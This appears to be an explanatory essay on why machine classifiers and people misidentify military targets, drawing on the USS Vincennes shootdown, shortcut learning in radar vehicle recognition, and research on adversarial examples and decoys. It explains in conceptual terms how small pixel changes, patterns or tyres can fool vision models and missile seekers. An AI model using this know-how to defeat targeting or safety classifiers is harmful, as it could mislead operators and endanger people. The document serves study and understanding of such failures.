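# Humanlike and alien errors: how machine classifiers and people misidentify targets

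## Two ways to misidentify a target

In a military operation, target identification means working out what a detected object is, such as whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, or a vehicle is a missile launcher or a lorry. For most of the history of warfare, people did this alone, using sight, instruments and inference, but software now does a growing part of it. Both people and software misidentify targets, but often for different reasons, which affects how far a force can rely on either.

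In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same picture still recognises the plane. Moore's remark did not include a measurement of the effect on the models.

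On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, fighting Iranian speedboats and expecting worse, mistook an approaching airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gave the death toll as 290. The crew never saw the airliner, so its appearance cannot have misled them.

### Classifiers, and where identification happens

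A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of labels. Engineers build one from training data, which are examples already labeled correctly. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit those examples. The program comes to depend on features, which are patterns in the input that help predict the label. In a modern neural network, engineers don't choose these features, and they may differ from the ones a person would use.

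Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained a standard image network on 7,393 pictures of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. For each new picture, the network assigns a probability to every breed. The most probable breed becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence score. On 18,500 new pictures from the web, the network named the right breed 76.9% of the time. It made 4,280 errors, and in 1,843 of them it labelled a cat as a dog or a dog as a cat.

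The usual training rule does little to discourage alien errors. For each training picture, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a husky, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.8 went to "malamute", a breed that people also confuse with huskies, or to "Persian cat".

A target can be identified at several points between the sensor and the decision to fire. Aboard the Vincennes, the radar found the aircraft and the Aegis combat system tracked it, but people had to identify it. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. He also thought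 that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. So a wrong label and a wrong decision to fire are separate failures, even when one follows the other within minutes.

In a missile with an image-matching seeker, the two steps are much closer together. Near the end of the flight, the seeker scans for possible targets and checks them against a library loaded beforehand. Classifiers are also used well before any weapon is. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, points to intelligence and surveillance, where programs sift more data than any staff could read. A wrong label there becomes part of a commander's understanding of the situation, and the original image may no longer exist for anyone to check.

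### Humanlike and alien errors

An error is humanlike if people given the same input, task and amount of time would tend to make it too, and alien if they would almost never make it. The terms describe errors, not the things that make them, so a classifier can make humanlike errors. Many errors fall between the two because some people would make them and others would not.

A classifier usually gets only a grid of pixels, whereas a soldier in the field also has depth, sound, movement and a briefing, so a fair comparison must show people the picture alone. The permitted answers must also match, since a person who may answer "I can't tell" has an option that a classifier with a fixed list of labels lacks. Time matters too, because people do much worse with a second to look than with a minute. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that image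 networks and people under a time limit had similar error rates but made different errors. The networks tended to rely on misleading details or textures and miss the object's overall structure. People tended to go wrong when the structure was ambiguous and only the details could have shown what the object was.

The test cannot equalise the experience of people and models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have a lifetime of varied encounters rather than a finite, controlled training set, so there is no simple way to say which images are as unfamiliar to a person as they are to a model. They also found that the test stops being useful when distortion is so heavy that people can only guess, because people then no longer err on the same images as one another and there is no shared human error for a machine to match.

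Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates draw the line differently, sorting errors by label. They call confusing two breeds of dog "human-like" and confusing a dog with a cat "non-human". For skin lesions, they count any confusion of malignant with benign as non-human, though they concede that people make some of these errors too. This works for finding harmful mistakes, which was their purpose, but it measures harm rather than similarity to human error. They also list as non-human a driving system's failure to recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky. That may be right, but testing it would require showing drivers the same view for the same length of time.

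A closer concept is the "strange error" that Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, attribute to machine classification. HLRS's *The strangest error* describes it as an error so bizarre that others would question the sanity of a person who made it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that reliability in a machine should not carry the same weight as reliability in a human expert, because the same success rate can hide different kinds of failure. An alien error need not be that bizarre, only one that people would not make.

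Whether an error counts as humanlike depends on which people are used for comparison. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner as the Vincennes and had received the same F-14 designation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, recounts that the Sides's captain noted the steady climb and the absence of a fighter's radar emissions and judged the contact to be civilian. His judgment doesn't establish that the Vincennes error was alien, because the Sides was not in the gunfight and her crew had neither the same task nor the same pressure. A person's "input" also includes what colleagues have just said. The fair comparison is with other crews in the Vincennes's position, but nobody can recreate that morning to test them.

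People also disagree in calmer settings. For *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo had three people judge whether each pair of photographs showed the same person. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity. Agreement was 0.51 on pairs that two face recognition systems had got right, but −0.05, no better than chance, on the 363 pairs that the systems had got wrong. For many of those 363 pairs, some people would make the same error as the machine and others would not.

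Calling an error humanlike or alien doesn't indicate how often the observer errs or how much damage results. A classifier that labels one image in a million absurdly makes alien errors but may still be far more accurate than any analyst. Expectation and haste, both thoroughly human causes, led to the catastrophic downing of the airliner.

### Seeing the cause and sharing the error

Whether a person can see what caused a machine's mistake is a separate question from whether a person would make the same mistake. People often confuse the two questions. Four cases show that their answers vary independently.

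| Case | Is the cause visible in the input? | Would people share the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes too small to notice | No | No |
| A visible pattern that fools only machines | Yes | No |
| A realistic decoy | Yes | Yes |
| A true sighting read through a false report | No | Yes, if they believe the report |

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The best-known kind involves changes to an image's pixels. Danks mentions pixel changes that lead a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, while people don't notice the changes and still see a turtle.

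Tape on a stop sign belongs in the second row. A few carefully placed pieces can make an autonomous vehicle drive through the junction, while a human driver sees the tape and stops. Tyres on a bomber belong in this row too, if Moore is right about their effect. A visible cause can be as hard to foresee as an invisible one, because an analyst could study the photograph closely and see the tyres without suspecting that a classifier would fail on it.

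A good decoy misleads people and machines in the same way, because it has the shape, and perhaps the heat and movements, of the real target. As a decoy improves, the error it causes becomes less alien and more humanlike. How good it has to be depends on who or what it is meant to fool. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, which may draw an imaging seeker but which a person studying a sharp satellite photograph can recognise as paint. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, warned that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone and that decoys now have to imitate an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life".

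The last row describes a context-driven error, a misidentification caused by a plausible but false belief about the situation rather than by the object's appearance alone. The sensor data may be entirely correct, as they were aboard the Vincennes. The mistake can't be explained from the data alone, but a person who had heard and believed the false report might well repeat it.

### The claim that machine mistakes are worse to live with

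Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the two kinds of error should be treated differently. They hold that machine mistakes stand out for their weirdness rather than their frequency or severity. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, so one slip in calculus suggests that more will follow. They become more common with fatigue and distraction, and they tend to come with signs of ignorance, since someone who is bad at calculus will often say so. Societies have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and marking the correct limb before surgery.

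On this account, AI systems, unlike people, make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects and are as confident when wrong as when right. Schneier and Sanders propose engineering systems to make more humanlike mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily in training. They also propose building new safeguards suited to these mistakes, such as asking a system the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which no human expert would tolerate.

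The argument is attractive but needs care here, because it comes from an essay that does not measure how far errors cluster and is mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The essay also concedes that some of the weirdness is familiar, since rewording a question changes people's answers in opinion polls as well as a chatbot's answers.

Image classifiers' outputs do give some indication of when their labels are wrong. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built a second program that flags likely errors using only the classifier's probabilities. On the pet pictures, 62% of the labels it flagged were wrong, compared with 23% of all labels. In the face recognition study, the machines' similarity scores also helped predict their errors. Neither test involved an opponent trying to make the machine confidently wrong, so the results qualify the claim about confidence without refuting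 it. People can also be confident when they are wrong. Investigators found that two key members of the Vincennes crew had become convinced that the contact was an F-14.

Danks gives the argument its military form. The conditions that trigger an adversarial attack are unintuitive, he writes, so people struggle to predict when one will work or what the system will do next, and no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer take a turtle for a rifle. Three claims are folded together here, each of them a comparison with human error in combat:

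- Alien machine errors are harder to anticipate: before the event, people are worse at saying which inputs will cause them and what the wrong answer will be.
- They are harder to explain: after the event, people are worse at finding what produced the error, and so at judging whether it will recur.
- They are harder to guard against: training, procedures, second sensors and human checks are less able to stop the error from leading to a wrong attack.

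An error that nobody could have predicted may be easy to catch if a person looks at the same image, which is why Danks recommends keeping people involved wherever possible. A second person helps less with a humanlike error, because they may well make it too. An error can also be fully understood and still get through. Moore complained that a force might spend six months retraining a model to cope with the tyres, only for the adversary to put something else on the wings the next day.

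## Errors from features that people do not use

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a lorry "missile launcher", while everyone shown the same photograph sees a lorry. This error could have several causes. The photograph may be an off-manifold input, one that the natural process behind the training data would not produce. For instance, someone may have added a pattern of dots that no lens or sensor would record. Training did not constrain the classifier's output on such pictures, so the label it gives is arbitrary. Alternatively, the photograph may contain a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts "launcher" in ordinary data but that a small change to the picture can create or erase. Or the classifier may depend on a shortcut, a cue that went with the label in training but is not part of what the label means. If most of the launchers in the training data stood on snow, the classifier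 may label a lorry on snow a launcher.

Different tests reveal these causes. To find a shortcut, a tester keeps the vehicle in the picture, changes the snow, and checks whether the label changes. A non-robust feature carries real information, so a second classifier trained on it alone should do better than chance on ordinary photographs. Off-manifold noise carries no such information, so a second classifier should learn nothing useful from it, and the errors it causes should stop when testers use only pictures that a camera could have taken.

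### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but guessed at random when position no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify the objects by position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature.

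One network seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for example from a metal token that appeared on a hospital's scans. It combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, but did badly on scans from new hospitals. Networks are usually tested on images held back from the collection used to train them, so the token appears in the test images too and the score does not show that the network relies on it.

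Military vehicle recognition is a well-documented case, because the ground around a vehicle can reveal which vehicle it is. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition in such images mainly on MSTAR, a public set showing ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had reported the problem as early as 2004. It also affects a newer, more varied set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, where accuracy with the vehicle removed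 was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Because that network's input never included a vehicle, the result establishes that the correct label can be predicted from the ground, but not that a network also given the vehicle uses the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined networks trained on whole MSTAR images. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and surrounding ground, then restored these regions to a blanked-out image one at a time, in every possible order. They measured each region's contribution as the average rise in the correct label's score when that region was restored. Across eight networks, the ground's share of the total contribution ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the 50% share drew only 27% from the vehicle, and it had the highest test accuracy of the eight.

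This dependence causes errors when the scene changes. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from the newer set and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the simple scenes to 22.8% on the cluttered ones. When the network was trained and tested on only a square around each vehicle, accuracy on the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%. The background was therefore misleading the network, but it explains only a small part of the fall, since accuracy stayed very low. The square did not remove all of the background, because it was 80 pixels wide and the vehicles typically measured about 45.

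Better pretraining did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the work with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two scored almost the same on whole images, so the standard test did not reveal the difference.

The angle from which the radar looks down can have a similar effect. With a 45° gap between the training angle and the test angle, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. When most types had such images, accuracy fell to 9.0% on the few types without them, and the network labeled most images of those few as one of the other types. The network had plausibly learned to use the look of the test angle as a cue for the types with training images at that angle. A force that photographs its own vehicles from every side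 and the enemy's from only a few could create the same imbalance.

Animals and people use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. People also use backgrounds, and recognise an object faster where they expect to find it, but they depend on the setting much less than classifiers do. An error caused by snow or grass is alien because the classifier relies so heavily on a cue that people can also see.

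Some shortcuts rely on features that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and file compression leave in a picture's pixels. These traces correlate with subject matter. In a collection of about 40 million web images, for example, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether networks exploit such correlations, the researchers recompressed a large training set with 22 combinations of compression settings and associated each class with one combination, weakly in some versions and strongly in others. The stronger the association, the better the network did on test pictures with the same association, but a strong association made it clearly worse on the original test pictures. When there was no association, the network's internal representation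 contained almost no information about the settings.

A compression trace is a shortcut because it is not part of what "football" means. It also resembles a non-robust feature because someone can alter it without changing anything a person would notice. Blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to grey during training greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to these traces, but these methods would not remove snow behind a vehicle.

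### Small changes with large effects

The formal definition of an adversarial example covers only changes that are small. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state it as two conditions. Let *x* be a picture, *c* its correct label, and δ a change to its pixel values. The changed picture *x* + δ is an adversarial example if:

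- the label to which the network gives the highest probability for *x* + δ is not *c*; and
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change stays within a small radius ε.

Researchers measure the size of a change to a picture in several ways, most often by the largest change to any single colour value. For CIFAR-10, a common test set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale that digital images use for colour. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and that no permitted change can make it mislabel. Researchers cannot try every change, so they estimate this share by running a set of strong attacks and counting the pictures that the network still labels correctly under all of them, though the true figure may be lower.

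These conditions use the radius in place of human judgement, on the assumption that a person would give the same label to any picture within it. Tyres on a bomber change some pixels by far more than the radius allows, but the error they cause may be just as alien as one that meets the conditions.

It may seem odd that such small changes can matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early explanation that needs only arithmetic. The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose each value may move by at most ε. The score changes most if every value with a positive weight moves up by ε and every value with a negative weight moves down by ε. Each move then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

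shift = ε × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and *n* is the number of input values.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Suppose the weights on these values average 0.01 in size, and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest change the file can record, in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In a common type of two-label classifier, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so this drop cuts confidence in a label from 95% to about 5%.

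The change is harmful because of its direction. If each value moved up or down by one step at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still fail on an adversarial change of the same size. The worst-case shift also grows with the number of values. With the same weights, it would be only 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values.

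Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A purely linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s got 1.6% wrong before the worst-case change and 99% wrong after it. The change was visible but left the digits easy to read. A neural network, which is not linear overall, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Because a single step in the worst direction was enough to cause these errors, they concluded that such networks are close enough to linear for the argument to hold.

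That conclusion has not held up well. *ReLU* and similar networks are made up of many linear pieces, so the argument applies exactly only if the original picture and its altered version fall within the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two lie in different pieces, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks work better when they take many small steps, correcting course after each, than when they take a single step. The extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear network. Small pushes can still add up across many pieces, so the arithmetic remains a good guide to why large inputs are vulnerable. But it takes the weights as given, and a larger picture would be no more vulnerable if its weights were proportionally smaller. It also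 doesn't explain why training produces these weights, which depends on the patterns in the data.

### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered pixels in adversarial examples contain patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers at the time regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the large number of input values or by quirks of a finite training set.

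They define useful and robust features for a classifier with two labels. Let *y* be +1 for a launcher and −1 for a lorry. A feature *f* is any rule that turns a picture into a number, and it is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. Suppose that *f* averages +0.5 on launchers and −0.5 on lorries, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is 0.5. Now suppose an adversary changes every picture within the permitted radius. If the changes can move *f* by at most 0.1, the average stays at 0.4 or above and the feature is robust. If they can move *f* by 0.8 in the wrong direction on every picture, the average drops to −0.3. The feature then indicates the wrong label on average, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

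The central experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs. The researchers chose another class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then gave it that label. Almost every label in the resulting training set looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

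| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the changes had been meaningless noise that happened to disrupt one network, the new network would have had nothing to learn from and would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. Instead, it recognised many dogs without ever having seen a correctly labelled one, so the faint patterns it had learned from must also occur in ordinary photographs. Off-manifold noise therefore cannot account for every error of this kind.

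The version with fixed new classes is the stricter test, although its scores are lower. Every dog in it was labeled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like to a person would call a real dog a cat and do worse than chance. In the random version, features visible to people might still have helped the network a little. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that attributes a small part of the accuracy to this.

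The same account explains why an altered picture that fools one network often fools another trained separately. The two networks have learned from similar data, so they are likely to have picked up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-class pictures and found that the designs which learned the most from them were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network. They also filtered a training set to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. A network trained on the filtered set in the ordinary way became considerably more robust, so the weakness depends on the data as well as on the training method.

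They limited their claim from the start, noting that adversarial examples might also have other causes and that Preetum Nakkiran had built some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. If a classifier is replaced by one trained on similar data, mistakes caused by these flaws should be less likely to recur than mistakes based on a shared pattern, which may well do so.

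Researchers also disagree about what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features at all, on the grounds that truly useful features should also let a network learn good general-purpose representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are closely connected to things people recognise. A network might respond to a small, distinctive part of a cat, such as its whiskers, which a slight change to the image can imitate or disrupt. On this view, the classifier uses some of the same cues as a person but gives far too much weight to a small part, so calling its features alien would overstate the difference.

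### Images that only a machine accepts

Some errors involve pictures that nothing in nature would produce. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static. Photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of all grids, and researchers call this region the manifold of natural images. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe the view that adversarial changes work by pushing a picture off this manifold. They compare this to visual illusions, which exploit habits of human vision that work well in natural scenes but mislead outside them.

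In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made what they called fooling images without starting from photographs. Their program varied images at random and kept the ones that raised a network's confidence in some label. For a network that read handwritten digits, the program soon produced static that the network labelled as a particular digit with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only about 22%, although for 45 of its 1,000 classes the program found static that scored at least 99%.

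Regular patterns fooled the photograph network more easily, and its median confidence in their labels was 88%. Many contained part of the labeled object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". People would not have named these objects unprompted, but they could often see the reason for a label once they knew it. These images are very different from the training data but still contain a pattern that predicts the label, so one error can have two of the causes.

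These networks date from the early 2010s, but Salvatore and colleagues have since found the same weakness in much newer ones and measured its extent. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats and any other image that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

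Nobody can list such a set, so they drew samples from it. Each sample began as random static. A program adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in the chosen class, kept every value within the range a picture allows, and stopped once confidence passed the threshold. They then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

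*d* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If images vary equally along three directions and not at all along the rest, *d* is 3² ÷ 3, or 3. If one direction has ten times the variation of the other two, *d* is 12² ÷ 102, or about 1.4, because a single direction dominates.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so *d* cannot exceed 3,072. For a standard network with about 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures, the perceptual manifold of a class had a dimension of about 3,060. Photographs of a class had a dimension of about 10 on this measure and about 20 on a second measure based on distances between neighbouring samples. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, takes larger pictures, with 150,528 values. Its perceptual manifolds had dimensions above 135,000, while the photographs used for comparison had a dimension of about 20.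 A string of random letters gave as large a manifold as the description "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like static.

The title refers to "exponential misalignment" because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed only ten settings, a set of dimension 10 would contain ten billion images, and the number of images in a set of dimension 3,060 would have more than 3,000 digits.

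A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every point. In a simplified model that replaced the real set with an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from low to full. On this account, adversarial examples exist because the network's "cat" region runs close to almost every photograph, so a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make the network label it "cat".

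Networks that resist attacks better should therefore have smaller perceptual manifolds, and random images should lie further from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. The manifolds' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, even though nobody had trained the networks to reduce it, and random images lay further from the manifolds as dimension fell. The same pattern held in a smaller set of networks for larger photographs.

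This evidence is a correlation, and training against attacks could produce both robustness and a smaller dimension without one causing the other. The two measurements are also not fully independent. Each sample starts as static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make a network accept it, the finished sample is still mostly static, so a short distance tends to produce a high measured dimension. The comparison with people is also rough, because it uses photographs of cats to represent everything a person would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in sketches, in odd colours and through heavy noise, so the human set must be larger than the photographs suggest. People do not see cats in static, though, and the human set would have to be vastly larger to close the gap.

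Even the most robust networks remain far from the human standard. Their perceptual manifolds had a dimension of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs, and most of their samples still looked like noise. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest-dimensional manifolds. People could recognise the horse, dog and deer samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, and the manifolds for these classes had dimensions between 80 and 140. Another network, with 43% robust accuracy, produced no recognisable samples, so a network can resist many small attacks and still classify noise as a frog. The robust networks' samples also varied in directions that matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

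### Whether the accounts compete

Salvatore and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that if non-robust features were the whole cause, robust networks would merely ignore certain features, but instead the entire perceptual manifold shrinks. They also object that accepting these features as legitimate means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. This second objection concerns what researchers should aim for and has no bearing on whether the 2019 experiment was right.

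The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Ilyas and colleagues explain where a network's sensitivities come from, and Salvatore and colleagues describe the shape of the resulting region of accepted images. The sensitivities could easily produce the region. A network that adds up thousands of faint patterns will accept any image that contains enough of them, whether or not it shows an object, and many kinds of static could contain enough. Training that discourages reliance on faint patterns would then shrink the whole region by removing many ways of reaching a high score.

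If this is right, a network trained on the filtered pictures from 2019 should have a smaller perceptual manifold than one trained on the originals. If the network became more robust but its manifold did not shrink, the manifold's dimension would look like a side effect of certain training methods. A second test would be to train a new network on static that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat", "dog" and so on, and then show it real photographs. If it classified them successfully, that would mean the static contains patterns found in nature, while failure would suggest that much of the region consists of bugs in one set of weights.

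Neither account is complete. Salvatore and colleagues cite work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that found some adversarial examples on the manifold of natural images, so off-manifold inputs cannot explain them all. A classifier can also rely on a shortcut whatever the size of its perceptual manifold. For example, a vehicle classifier that rejected all static and resisted every small change to an image's pixels could still have learned to associate launchers with snow. It would then mistake a lorry photographed in winter for a launcher.

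## Errors from plausible but false context

People can mistake a lorry for a missile launcher because they expect to see one, even when nothing in the picture suggests a launcher. An analyst who has just heard that launchers will use a certain road tonight may see one in the same dim shape that would have looked like a lorry the night before.

One way to explain this is to treat perception as inference. What reaches the eye or the radar screen usually fits more than one object, so observers combine it with what they already believe about which objects are likely. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to combine the two.

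### Combining evidence with expectation

Suppose a radar contact must be either hostile or civilian. Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds of "hostile" after the evidence = odds of "hostile" before it × *L*,

where *L* is the probability of this evidence if the contact is hostile, divided by its probability if the contact is civilian. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the contact behave in a way that is ten times as likely for a civilian aircraft as for a hostile one, so that *L* is 1/10. Three observers see the same behaviour but start from different beliefs.

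| Probability of "hostile" before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of "hostile" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 990 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 10 | 47% |

None of these observers reasons badly. Evidence that nearly settles the matter on a quiet day leaves the odds close to even for someone who is almost sure that an attack is coming. The starting belief, called the prior, is reasonable too, since an observer who ignored a true warning would make more mistakes. The rule gives only a probability, and a captain who fears losing the ship may fire even when that probability is well below 50%.

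Further evidence should gradually correct a wrong prior. If the observer who started at 90% makes another observation that favours "civilian" by ten to one, the probability of "hostile" falls from 47% to 8%. This works only if the observations are independent. Suppose four people each report a sign that is three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one. The odds of "hostile" should rise by a factor of 81 if each person saw the sign separately, but only by a factor of three if three of them are repeating what the fourth said.

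Now suppose the contact is an airliner, and take the observer who starts at 90%. The judgement can go wrong in three ways:

- Sound inference from a false premise: the 90% rests on a false report. If the figure without that report was 50%, the observer should have finished at 9% but finishes at 47%, although every later step is correct.
- Evidence misread to fit the premise: the observer expects a dive and takes a climb for one. If a dive is ten times as likely for a hostile aircraft, the odds go from 9 to 1 up to 90 to 1, or about 99%.
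- Evidence never looked at: the observer does not check whether the aircraft is climbing, and stays at 90%.

Misreading does the most damage because it turns evidence against the premise into evidence for it, so watching longer can make the observer more certain of something false. Investigators with a good record can tell the faults apart. If people reasoned from a false premise, their reports match the data but their conclusion is wrong. If they misread the evidence, their reports contradict the data. If nobody looked, the record contains data that nobody acted on.

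### The USS Vincennes

The combat system of the USS Vincennes recorded the position, altitude and speed of every contact, and investigators for the U.S. Department of Defense compared the recordings with the crew's testimony about Iran Air Flight 655.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which the airliner took off. Iranian fighters had flown from the same field during a battle with American forces in April. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend, and the ship was already firing at Iranian gunboats. All of this was true, so expecting an attack was not in itself an error. But some of the expectation came from local directives, which had crews label every track that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, then head of US Central Command,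 ordered a correction to that guidance after the incident.

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. About three minutes after the airliner took off, an operator on the Vincennes saw the Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and mistakenly announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was sending only a Mode III code. The operator had selected it as it left the airfield, but the device that received replies did not follow a selected aircraft automatically and kept monitoring the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators found this plausible but could not confirm the source.

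Everyone else was now relying on one person's mistake about where a signal came from. The crew reported to its commanders that an F-14 was approaching, and an operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand in acknowledgment, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

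According to the inquiry, Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The misreading began after that, when the sailor coordinating the air picture repeatedly reported that it was descending. The tapes and the crew's accounts of the last minute differ on several points.

| | The ship's recorded data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
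| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering towards an attack position |

The inquiry, advised by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, explained the gap as "scenario fulfillment". Under stress, and already convinced that the contact was an F-14, the coordinator seemed to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The term describes a person who has a correct number on the screen and sincerely reports something else.

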